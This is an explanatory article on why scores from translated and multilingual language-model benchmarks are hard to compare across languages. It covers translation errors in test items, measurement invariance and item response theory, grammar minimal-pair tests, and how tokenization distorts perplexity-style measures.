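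In the follow-up, models were about 6 to 8 points less accurate on items with translation errors. Suppose 20% of the items in one language and 50% in another contain errors, and each error lowers accuracy on its item by seven points. Models would then score about two points lower in the second language even if they were equally skilled in both. Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the ranking of the models, presumably because they were all tested on the same flawed items. So a flawed French test could still identify the best model for French while exaggerating the gap between that model's French and English performance.

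Some faults come from the English original. One ARC question says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* audited MILU and found that questions collected in the target language have faults too. Cleaning changed scores most in the languages with the most faults.

People who checked individual languages also found many errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers judged only 20% of a sample from a machine-translated Icelandic version of ARC to be sound, against 55% for a version localised for Icelandic readers. The reviewers counted clumsy language as well as factual errors, so this does not mean that 80% of the answers were wrong. The contrast with the 72.6% for ARC in EU20 shows how much an audit's result can depend on the language, the translation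 and the standard for an error.

In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) manually checked French and Telugu test sets that other researchers had built partly automatically. When they ran several models on the original and corrected versions, some results in each language differed by almost 10%. They recommend giving test sets version numbers, as software has, because a correction can otherwise look like an improvement in the models.

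Sometimes the answer key belongs to a different question. Lin and colleagues found two items in their sample of 228 from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU that were unrelated to the English items with the same numbers. They noticed because the correct letters differed. With four options, two unrelated questions will have the same correct letter about a quarter of the time, so comparing letters alone would miss some cases.

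### When the question stops making sense

A label can also fail because its question no longer applies to the translated text. In *PrOnto*, Gessler (2023) attached grammatical annotations of an English New Testament to the matching verses of translations in 859 languages. Gessler checked samples in Hindi by hand to see how well this worked.

| Task | Items checked | Question still makes sense | Label is right |
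|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence a statement, a question or a command? | 100 | – | 95 |
| Do two verses use a verb in the same sense? | 50 | 36 | 30 |
| Does a verb have the same number of participants in two verses? | 50 | 34 | 29 |

In the second task, a model is given a sense of an English verb that occurs in the first verse and must decide whether that sense also occurs in the second. The question works in Hindi only if the first Hindi verse contains a matching word. In one verse, the English translators wrote that people should not let others' filthy lives "rub off on" them. The Hindi version refers to hating stained clothes and has no word for "rub", so neither "yes" nor "no" would be a meaningful answer.

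The question no longer made sense for 14 of the 50 pairs in this task, and for another six it made sense but had the wrong label. A Hindi speaker can correct a wrong label but has to replace or remove a question that does not apply. A perfect model would score around 74%, because it would be marked wrong on all six mislabeled pairs and would match the arbitrary labels on only about half of the 14 pairs whose question does not apply. The best model Gessler tested scored 97.75% in English, where the labels were made for the text.

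The choice of translation also contributed, even within English. When Gessler attached the same labels to a different English Bible, the best score on this task was 79.08%, close to the 77.43% for French and 79.74% for Japanese. The second Bible's archaic wording may have made it harder for the models, but the labels evidently depended on one translator's choice of verbs. Whether a sentence is a statement, a question or a command depends much less on such choices. That label stayed correct in 95 of 100 cases, although always answering "statement" would have been right in 86 of the 100.

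### Can agents still complete translated tasks?

A translated agent task is faulty if it requires a different final database state from the English original. *SEATauBench* tested for this by having three models attempt each customer-service task three times and counting the task as solvable if at least one of the nine attempts succeeded.

| Language | Solvable airline tasks | Solvable retail tasks | Solvable telecom tasks |
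|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.0% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Vietnamese | 84.0% | 91.2% | 94.7% |
| Filipino | 84.0% | 85.1% | 99.1% |
| Thai | 86.0% | 83.7% | 96.5% |
| Indonesian | 82.0% | 82.5% | 95.6% |

A success is good evidence that the translated task still leads to the expected result, but nine failures do not prove that the task is broken. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all nine attempts will fail only 4% of the time. If translation lowers the chance to 10% because the models are weaker in that language, all nine will fail 39% of the time, even though the task is sound.

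The researchers examined 16 tasks that models had solved in English but not in translation. They mainly blamed unfinished sequences of steps, but accepted that translation might have contributed. The faults they describe, such as failing to add mobile data, come from telecom, and the table also shows 16 unsolved telecom tasks, so they seem not to have examined airline or retail tasks, where the gaps were larger. In retail, models solved 15 fewer tasks in Indonesian than in English.

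Retail also had a known translation problem. In 2,849 of 14,890 translated order items, the product's name in the order differed from its name in the shop's catalogue. These mismatches probably did not cause most of the failures, because Vietnamese had the most mismatches but the highest retail solvability of the five translated versions, while Filipino had by far the fewest and still fell more than ten points below English.

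Native speakers reviewed 1,004 pieces of translated text and found four errors serious enough to change the correct action or result. One Indonesian translation confused a gift card with a credit card, which could send a refund to the wrong place. The error rate was 0.4% per piece of text, but an agent reads many pieces during a task. If each task depended on 20 of them, about 8% of tasks would contain a serious error. The researchers made 2,894 corrections but released them separately, and the published scores come from the uncorrected version.

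### When checking is enough

Defenders of translated tests can reasonably reply that most of these faults come from low-effort translation. In *P-MMEval* (2024), a professional team reviewed GPT-4o's translations of several tests, changed up to 82.5% of the items in a dataset and removed items that did not translate well. These steps should leave far fewer wrong labels, though removing items limits the test to content that translates easily. The Icelandic results also favour human involvement, but a test with only 55% sound items is still poor.

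Professional translation alone is not enough, since XNLI was professionally translated and still has some wrong labels. A reviewer who checks each Chinese sentence against its English source may approve both sentences in a pair and miss that the relation between them has changed. Someone who has not seen the answer key has to answer the translated item to catch this. Even this check cannot fix labels that depend on readers' reactions. Conneau and colleagues cite 2016 research in which people judged the sentiment of Arabic sentences and their English translations differently, mostly for cultural reasons.

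The defence is strongest for arithmetic. The answer to a maths problem depends on a few quantities and how they relate, and any competent speaker can solve the translated problem and check the result against the original answer. Peter and colleagues found that translation errors distort comparisons between languages on a standard maths test, and they propose a partly automatic way to check for such errors at scale. Maths problems can be mistranslated, as the Slovenian metres and the low share of clean GSM8K items show, but the errors are unusually easy to find and correct. The defence is next strongest for factual questions with a single short answer, although a correct label does not guarantee that the translated question is equally hard.

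Researchers can check a sample of items instead of the whole test. If speakers of a language answer 150 randomly chosen items and find no changed labels, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the labels in that language's test have changed. With 50 items, the limit is 6%. This works well for sums, where rechecking the answer settles any mismatch. For inference, a mismatch may be the checker's mistake, since annotators reproduced only 85% of the XNLI labels even in English. A bilingual reviewer therefore has to compare both versions before changing a label.

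## Do translated questions stay equally hard?

A translated question can keep its correct answer and still become easier or harder. If an English question depends on a rare word and its translation uses an everyday one, speakers of the other language will do better on it even if they are no more able. People who translate student exams have studied this problem for decades, and researchers have recently begun to apply their methods to language models.

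### What equal measurement requires

Formally, a test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of every result, whatever group they belong to:

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

Here X stands for the answers, θ (theta) for ability, and g for the group, such as the language version. The groups may still differ in ability. If Estonian students are better at maths than Chilean students, an invariant test will show that difference. The definition only rules out systematic differences between the answers of Estonians and Chileans who are equally good at maths.

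Psychologists usually check for invariance in steps. They often assume that the score on each item depends on ability in this way:

item score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading is how fast scores rise with ability. Each form of invariance in the table adds a condition to the one above it.

| Form | What must be equal in every group | What researchers can then compare |
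|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which ability | The general structure of the test |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How ability relates to something else, such as years of schooling |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average ability, if items have continuous scores |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | Average scores on right-or-wrong items |

Most benchmarks for language models mark each answer right or wrong and report the average. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) showed in *Does strict invariance matter?* that comparing such averages requires strict invariance, although many guides for researchers recommend only scalar invariance. In some of their simulations, unequal noise produced a statistically significant difference between equally able groups 19.5% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

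Because a right-or-wrong item has a threshold, the amount of noise can change how often a model succeeds even when its ability and the threshold stay the same. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its ability plus random noise exceeds the item's threshold, which is one unit above its ability. The model succeeds 16% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 31% of the time if the standard deviation is 2.

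Comparing individuals is harder than comparing averages. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) showed that two people from different groups with the same score can have different expected abilities even when scalar invariance holds. Suppose models average 80% in English and 50% in Swahili, and one model scores 80% in both. Its Swahili score is unusually high and probably includes some luck. If 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models, the best estimate of its true score is 77% in Swahili (50 + 0.9 × 30) and 80% in English.

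### A translated entrance exam

A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder or easier in one language than in another for candidates of similar ability. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999), in *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, looked for DIF in the Russian translation of Israel's Hebrew university entrance test. They used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares candidates with similar total scores. If Russian speakers do worse on a question than Hebrew speakers with the same totals, the question has probably become harder in translation.

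The researchers found DIF in 34% of the verbal items, including 45% of sentence completions and 65% of analogies. Most of the affected analogies favoured the Russian speakers, so translation can make a question easier as well as harder. The main causes of DIF were changes in word difficulty, format and content, and differences in cultural relevance.

In a later interview, cApStAn's *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests*, Allalouf explained that an analogy question may have only ten words, so a change in the difficulty of even one word matters. Single words have less influence in a long reading passage.

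Revising the questions helped in most cases. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) reports that a panel rewrote 37 of the affected items. DIF fell in 27 of them, significantly in 12, but rose in eight. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because items chosen for high DIF tend to show less of it when retested.

### How item response theory describes difficulty

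Matching candidates by total score works less well when the total itself contains many shifted items. *Item response theory* (IRT) instead estimates every test-taker's ability and every item's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If translation makes the item 1.14 units harder, that chance falls to 1/(1 + exp(1.14)), or about 24%. The same shift lowers a stronger model's chance by less, from 90% to 74% or from 99% to 97%.

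A richer version adds *discrimination*, which is how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If an item has a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above its difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, these rates are 62% and 38%.

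If translation changes an item's discrimination, no single number describes how much harder the item has become. Suppose discrimination falls from 2 to 0.5 while difficulty stays the same. The item then becomes harder for strong models and easier for weak ones. A model two units above the item's difficulty sees its chance of answering correctly drop from 98% to 73%, while the chance for a model two units below rises from 2% to 27%.

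The third version adds *guessing*, the chance that even a very weak test-taker answers correctly:

P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

For a question with four options, guessing might be around 0.25.

### How PISA handles shifted items

PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, uses the version with difficulty and discrimination for its right-or-wrong items. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the test. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025.

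The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how its statisticians look for items that work differently across countries and languages. They start with one difficulty and one discrimination per item, shared by all students. For each combination of country and language, they compare the actual success rate at every level of ability with the rate that the shared values predict. If the two rates differ by more than a set limit, that group gets its own values for the item. The statisticians start with a generous limit and tighten it gradually to keep as many shared values as possible.

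An item with values specific to one group still helps to measure students within that group, but not to compare them with students elsewhere. In the 2022 mathematics test, 115 of the 125 groups used the shared values for over 85% of the items, according to the OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where 34 of 87 items needed their own values. The OECD could not establish a strong link between those scores and the international scale.

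### The same method applied to language models

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard applied item response theory to two translated tests. They gave MGSM to 102 models in 11 languages, and a 400-question version of Global MMLU to 103 models in seven languages. MGSM is the set of 250 school maths problems on which Peter and colleagues had traced most of GPT-5's French gap to faulty translations and scoring. Global MMLU is a collection of exam questions, some of which its makers labelled as culturally specific.

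All the models were openly available and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and together they gave 568,900 answers. Dhar and colleagues fitted all three versions of item response theory separately in each language, and for Global MMLU also in each of six subject areas. They then checked whether items kept the same order from one language to another. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

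| Property of the items | MGSM, average correlation between languages | Global MMLU, average correlation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (simplest version) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Difficulty was the most stable property, but it was only moderately stable. On MGSM, the correlation in item difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian and 0.19 between French and Telugu. On average, an MGSM item's difficulty rank had a standard deviation of 48.5 places across the languages, compared with about 70 if the order had been random in every language.

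Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with a correlation of 0.10. Imprecise estimates explain only part of this. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves and estimated discrimination separately in each half, using the same language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61. The loadings in the table of invariance play much the same role as discrimination, so the low correlation between languages is evidence against even metric invariance.

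Dhar and colleagues also checked whether similar European languages had inflated the agreement on difficulty. They removed all Indo-European languages and recalculated Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings at once. On MGSM it rose from 0.544 to 0.560, so they concluded that the similar languages had not inflated it. But W also tends to rise when there are fewer rankings. With n languages, the average correlation is

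(n × W − 1) / (n − 1)

Without the European languages, the average correlation by this formula fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. The European languages had therefore raised the agreement somewhat, although only five languages remained on MGSM and three on Global MMLU.

### How many items shifted

Dhar and colleagues next looked for individual items that had become harder or easier relative to English. Models may be worse at Thai than at English, which would make every Thai item look harder. To allow for this, they chose *anchor items*, the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. If the anchors average 0.8 units harder in Thai, for example, they subtract 0.8 from the difficulty of every Thai item. Any remaining difference between an item's Thai and English difficulty counts as a shift.

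MGSM had 63 anchors, which left 187 items to test in each language. At the usual 5% threshold, about nine of these would look significant even if none had shifted. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when few items stand out and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items shifted significantly in difficulty. The share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, with Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, but Swahili accounted for much of that.

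| Global MMLU version | Items with a significant shift | Average size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the average would be 24.3%. These shares are higher than PISA's figures for most groups, but the two are not directly comparable because PISA judges items by the size of the misfit, and national experts review its items before the main test.

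The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Across both tests, Dhar and colleagues estimate that this changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, and by about 38 points for items with significant shifts. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show how much lower a language's total score is. If half the items became 1.14 units harder and half 1.14 units easier, a model with a 50% chance on every item would still score 50%.

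More items shifted in the maths test, which is surprising because Allalouf considers maths questions less complicated to translate than verbal ones. The choice of languages cannot fully explain this, because even the most stable language on MGSM had more shifted items than Spanish, French, German, Chinese or Japanese on Global MMLU. But the average shift was smaller on MGSM, probably because the method estimated difficulty more precisely and so smaller shifts were statistically significant. The share of flagged items therefore depends on how easily shifts can be detected in a test as well as on how many there are.

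### Is science more stable?

In Global MMLU, question difficulty correlated between languages at an average of 0.59 for science and medicine and 0.49 for the other subjects. Dhar and colleagues describe science subjects as reliably more stable and suggest that scientific facts and reasoning depend less on culture.

By their own count, however, science, technology, engineering and mathematics together had the highest share of significant shifts of the six subject areas, at 45.1%, compared with 25.9% for medicine and 23.5% for the humanities. Both results can be true if the science questions range more widely in difficulty, because a very easy question and a very hard one can each move by a unit without changing places. Science questions may therefore keep their order better, but this does not make their scores safer to compare across languages.

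Model rankings carried over between languages better than question difficulty did. Dhar and colleagues selected half the questions using difficulties estimated in one language, then checked whether that half ranked models in another language as the full test did. For models left out of the estimation, the correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. A random half of the MGSM questions did just as well, at 0.96, so almost any large selection of them would rank these models similarly. Also using discrimination and guessing to select questions lowered the Global MMLU correlation to 0.73.

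### What the anchors take for granted

The anchor method assumes that the anchors have not changed in difficulty. If every Swahili question became one unit harder because the translator preferred formal vocabulary, the anchors would become harder too. The correction would subtract the whole unit, so no question would appear to have shifted, and the models would appear one unit less able in Swahili.

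More data cannot solve this, because the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding one to every difficulty has the same effect on the answers as subtracting one from every ability. Choosing anchors by their place in the difficulty order does not help either, because shifting every difficulty by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

A similar ambiguity arises when scores change on only some questions. Suppose that in English, models correctly answer 50% of word problems about money and 50% of those about time. In Swahili, they still answer 50% of the money problems correctly, but only 24% of the time problems. The conclusion depends on which questions we assume are equally hard in both languages (the anchors).

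| Anchors | Models' ability in Swahili | Apparent change in the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Money questions | Same as in English | Time questions are 1.14 units harder |
| Time questions | 1.14 units lower | Money questions are 1.14 units easier |

Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as a bilingual reviewer's finding that the time questions use an obscure Swahili expression. If researchers used items that need no translation, such as bare equations, as anchors, models would appear about equally able in every language, and any weakness in reading Swahili would count as a shift in the word problems' difficulty.

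Ranking items by stability also tends to favour very easy and very hard ones, because an item near either end of the difficulty order has less room to move. Nearly all models get such items right, or nearly all get them wrong, so their exact difficulty is hard to estimate. They may therefore be less precise anchors than ordinary items would be.

### Which models took the test

A question's difficulty depends on which models attempt it. Small models are often weak in Swahili or Telugu, and a model that can barely interpret a question may answer it almost at random. Such guessing would change the order of difficulty even if the translation were perfect, and could explain some of the high shares in those languages.

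Dhar and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to larger models. Shifts in difficulty should usually matter less for a model that can easily answer all the questions, since a shift of 1.14 units lowers a 99% chance of success by only two points. The exception is a translation that makes a question unanswerable for any model. Repeating the study with leading models would require harder questions, because item response theory cannot estimate an item's relative difficulty when every model answers it correctly.

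There is also less evidence than the number of models suggests. PISA's method assumes that students answer independently of one another. Dhar and colleagues took their models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Sühr and colleagues point out that many models on it derive from a few common base models. Models with the same base probably share mistakes, which would violate PISA's assumption.

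With 102 independent models, each with a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, a shift of about 0.55 units would be significant before the correction for multiple tests. If the models were so alike that they provided only as much information as 25 independent ones, the shift would have to be about 1.1 units. That is close to the average shift on MGSM, so the true share of detectable shifts could be well below 48.3%.

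### Removing shifted items

Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating shifted items or removing them. Removing them makes a comparison less dependent on individual translation faults and also removes some scoring errors. For example, if the scoring program cannot read large numbers written the French way, problems with large answers will look harder in French relative to other problems, and so will show up as shifted. But if the program misreads a fixed share of answers to every kind of question, the lower score will look much like lower ability.

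Removing items from many languages at once can leave very little of the test. On MGSM, a different set of items may shift in each of the ten translations. If these shifts were independent, a tested item would have about a 0.1% chance of passing in all ten, and little would remain except the 63 anchors. In practice, more would survive because the same items probably shift in several languages. If only 63 questions remained, a score near 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with 5 points for the full 250. PISA gives an item separate values in some groups, which discards less data, but the comparison between groups still depends on the items they share.

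Removing questions can also change what a test measures. Dropping 65% of the analogies from the Israeli exam would have left a test with much less reasoning by analogy. Some shifts in difficulty also reflect real gaps in a model's skill. A model trained on plenty of everyday Swahili but almost no Swahili medical text may do badly on perfectly translated questions about the kidneys, and the method will flag them as shifted. Deleting them would raise the model's Swahili score by hiding a weakness that matters to a Swahili-speaking nurse. Someone who knows both languages should therefore read each flagged question before deciding whether to correct, remove or keep it.

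## Can a test be comparable when grammars and scripts differ?

Better translation cannot repair a question about a grammatical rule that the other language does not have. Tests of grammar run into this problem directly. Many of them consist of *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is correct:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

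A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it passes a pair of sentences if it gives the correct one the higher probability. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, so random choices would score about 50% in every language. The model does not have to follow instructions or interpret a label name, which removes two of the confounds that affect prompts.

This pair tests subject-verb agreement, the rule that a verb's form must match its subject. Chinese verbs have only one form, so a Chinese version of the pair cannot exist. Arabic distinguishes one, two and more than two, Swahili sorts its nouns into about ten classes, and Georgian has at least four classes of verbs. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives these examples but does not settle how to compare models fairly when a rule is more complex in one language than in another.

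### Keeping only what the languages share

CLAMS, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2020, contains minimal pairs in five languages, including English, German, Hebrew and Russian. According to *RuBLiMP* (2024), which describes a later Russian test, the makers of CLAMS translated an English word list and adapted English sentence templates. They could not carry everything over. *Apples to Apples?* names three differences between languages that shaped the tests they could use:

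- Dropped pronouns: in some languages, speakers can leave out "I" or "you" because the verb's ending identifies the subject. Changing the verb may then produce a different correct sentence instead of an error.
- Person: most English verbs have a special present-tense form only for "he", "she" and "it", while German and Russian also distinguish "I" from "you".
- Negative polarity items: words such as "ever" usually need a negative or a question. "Nobody has ever called" is correct and "Somebody has ever called" is not, but similar words in other languages follow different rules.

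The finished test covers only subject-verb agreement. This makes the five versions more alike, but it leaves out the grammatical features that Russian has and English lacks. Even a shared template can be easier in one language than in another. In "the author near the senators laughs", the form of "senators" does not show that it is not the subject. In Russian its case ending would show this, so a model could score higher in Russian because of this extra clue.

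### Agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 101 languages and more than 128,000 pairs. A program searches the Universal Dependencies treebanks for a sentence with a noun as subject, finds another form of the verb in a database of word forms, and swaps it in.

The new sentence has to be wrong, but sometimes it is acceptable. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb. In the Turkish treebanks, 84% of plural subjects that came before the verb did so, compared with 1% in Dutch. The team therefore counted how often subjects and verbs matched in each language and discarded any kind of agreement that was clearly optional, but kept those where the counts were inconclusive. In 14 of the 101 languages, no kind of agreement passed their test for strictness, so some of the "wrong" sentences in those languages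 may be acceptable.

This procedure suits each language's grammar, but it also makes the test different for each language. Verbs agree with their subjects in number in 90 of the languages, in person in 87 and in gender in 34. The models distinguished correct from incorrect agreement most confidently for person, possibly because "I" and "you" are a few very common words, whereas a model has to learn the gender of each noun separately. A language with many pairs about person may therefore score higher than one with many pairs about gender.

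Danish and Swedish verbs do not change with the subject, so the 50 Danish and 201 Swedish pairs presumably concern participles, such as "painted" in "the houses are painted". The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 100% in both languages but 91.0% in Icelandic, which has 2,801 pairs and a much richer system of verb endings. The model may know Danish better than Icelandic, or the Danish test may just be easier.

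The number of pairs varies even more, from seven in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian. Every model scored 100% in Gujarati, while the best score in Old Russian was 80.0%. A model that gets only 65% of such pairs right on average would get all seven right about 5% of the time, so a perfect Gujarati score can come from a model with quite weak grammar. The Old Russian score is precise to about one percentage point, but Old Russian is a medieval language that is rare in models' training data. Adding Gujarati pairs would make the Gujarati score more reliable, but it would not make the two tests equally hard. The tests also differ because the program takes its sentences from inconsistent treebanks.

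How a model splits words into tokens also affects its score. Jumelet and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail when the correct verb form split into more tokens than the incorrect one. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an extra token tends to lower it. Tokenization alone could therefore give a model different scores on two languages in which agreement is equally difficult.

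Models can still be compared within one language, where all of them are tested on the same pairs. The Goldfish models are small and each was trained on text in a single language, yet they significantly outperformed every multilingual model in 14 languages. In Icelandic, the Goldfish model scored 98.4% and the best multilingual model 96.0%.

A language's score also depends on which grammatical rule the test covers. *BLiMPPI* (2026) reports results for pairs based on polarity items alongside MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs. Averaged over six models, Icelandic scored 86.4% on agreement and 66.7% on polarity items, while Greek scored 98.6% and 87.5%. Armenian scored higher than Slovak on agreement (91.8% to 90.3%) but lower on polarity items (73.4% to 80.7%).

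That reversal comes from a single model. EuroLLM, trained mainly on European languages, passed only 14.3% of the 42 Armenian polarity pairs. Without EuroLLM, Armenian leads Slovak on both tests. The order of languages by average score can therefore depend on which models are included.

### The hardest sentences in each language

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) replaces the shared grammar task with a separate one for each language. Three professional linguists in each of 30 languages wrote sentences that test points of grammar absent from English. In Fijian, for example, "eat" is *kana* in general but *kania* when the sentence names what someone eats. English has its own set, which covers difficult points such as "if I were".

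A sentence qualified only if at least two of five chosen models misjudged it. The other two linguists then checked whether it was indisputably right or wrong, and about 83% of the candidates passed this check. The team selected the 50 hardest correct and 50 hardest incorrect sentences in each language from those that passed.

The benchmark asks each model, in English, whether the sentence contains an error. It scores the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. For a model that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect sentences,

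MCC = 2 × accuracy − 1

In tests between March and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.36, answering about 68% of items correctly. The median model scored −0.02. The scores are low largely because the items were selected for difficulty. The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on sentences the linguists wrote without selecting for difficulty.

Burkert and colleagues tell readers not to compare the grammar scores across languages, because "there is no language-independent scale of grammatical difficulty". For example, nearly all models performed at or below chance in Polish, while most did better than chance in Kinyarwanda. It is hard to believe that the models know Kinyarwanda better, since Polish makes up about 2% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training, and Kinyarwanda about 0.003%.

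The qualifying rule alone can produce such a result. If models are good at Polish, the linguists have to look for rarer errors until two of the five models fail, so the questions get harder and the score can stay near zero. Models can still be compared with each other in Polish, including older models with newer ones, although the five models used for selection start at a disadvantage.

Asking a model to judge grammar is also a different test from comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. Research in English has found that prompting tends to underestimate models' grammatical ability. But Burkert and colleagues cite a preliminary Mandarin experiment from 2023 in which models chose the right sentence about 80% of the time when prompted and about 60% when scored by probability. If the better method depends on the language, using the same method for every language does not treat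 them equally.

The benchmark's other main task is meant for comparing languages. A model translates the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three other models judge how much of the meaning survived, which only requires comparing the two English versions. On the 50 hardest sentences, the average score (from 0 to 1) was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian.

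Burkert and colleagues accept these scores as a comparison of what users would experience, but not of the models' underlying ability in each language. Some meaning is harder to preserve in one language than another. Finnish uses the same pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so a perfect Finnish translation of "she dismissed his concerns" may come back into English as "he dismissed her concerns" even though the model made no mistake.

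### Choosing easy tests

The opposite approach is to select grammar tests on which models score well. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) checks whether its models had learned the basics of several languages, using MultiBLiMP where possible. From a Chinese test, it keeps only the sentence types on which earlier models had scored above 85%. From a Japanese test, it removes rules that link distant words, where scores had been as low as 17%, and keeps four areas of grammar with scores of at least 85%.

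This is a sensible way to detect a model that has failed to learn a language. It cannot show that a model is equally good at Chinese and Japanese, because the researchers chose both tests for their high scores. For Indonesian, they found no suitable test and instead reported how well the models predicted unseen text. Researchers can measure this in any language with written text, without grammar questions, labels or graders.

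### Four ways to measure prediction

A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The less likely the actual token was, the higher the cost. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits, since 1/8 is ½ × ½ × ½. Adding up the cost of every token in a sentence gives its *sentence-level negative log-likelihood*, or sentence total for short:

sentence total = −Σ log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

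A lower total means that the model predicted the sentence better. Three common measures divide the total by the length of the text:

perplexity = 2^(sentence total / number of tokens)

bits per character = sentence total / number of characters

bits per byte = sentence total / number of bytes

A perplexity of 32 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. A *byte* is the unit in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Chinese character three.

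The choice of unit can change which language seems best. In the following invented example, a model reads one sentence in three languages:

| | English | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Characters | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Bytes | 50 | 45 | 92 |
| Sentence total (bits) | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Perplexity | 32 | 64 | 16 |
| Bits per character | 1.20 | 4.40 | 1.44 |
| Bits per byte | 1.20 | 1.47 | 0.78 |

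English has the lowest sentence total and the fewest bits per character. Russian has the highest sentence total but the lowest perplexity and the fewest bits per byte, because its total is divided by more tokens and bytes.

*Apples to Apples?* reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English, scored 97% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs in English and 43% in Russian, slightly worse than guessing. Yet its perplexity was 49.8 on English sentences and 9.5 on their Russian translations, an apparently much better result in Russian.

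The published averages imply that GPT-2 cut an English sentence into about 25 tokens and a Russian one into about 110, many of them single letters or parts of letters. Such fragments are often easy to guess, because nearly every Russian letter starts with one of the same two bytes. The sentence total was 99 in English and 249 in Russian, so it put the languages in the expected order. (The study uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the order.)

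Newer models divide text differently too. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer text can take roughly six times as many tokens with one company's tokenizer as with another's. A perplexity score therefore depends partly on the tokenizer.

### Fifty small models in ten languages

The main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* was designed to separate these effects from real differences in prediction. It used 50 small models, five for each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Each model was trained on only one language, and the five models for each language had vocabularies of about 8,000 to 82,000 tokens. The training texts were translations of one another, mostly film subtitles, so no language had more content than the rest.

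The researchers then tested all the models on translated sentences from FLORES-200, a standard collection in more than 200 languages, and checked whether each measure simply tracked text length. A correlation of −1 would mean that longer texts always had lower, and so apparently better, scores.

| Measure | Length counted in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
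| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence total | Tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence total | Bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence total | Characters | −0.38 |

In every language, perplexity favoured models with small vocabularies, which split text into more tokens. Chinese always ranked last on bits per byte and bits per character because it expresses the same content in fewer characters and fewer bytes. A measure based on how highly a model ranks the correct next token also varied with the number of tokens. Results were similar for six larger models in three languages.

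None of the correlations for the sentence total was statistically significant. However, those for bytes and characters rest on only ten languages, so a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. The experiment shows that the sentence total depends much less on text length than the other measures do, but it does not rule out some influence.

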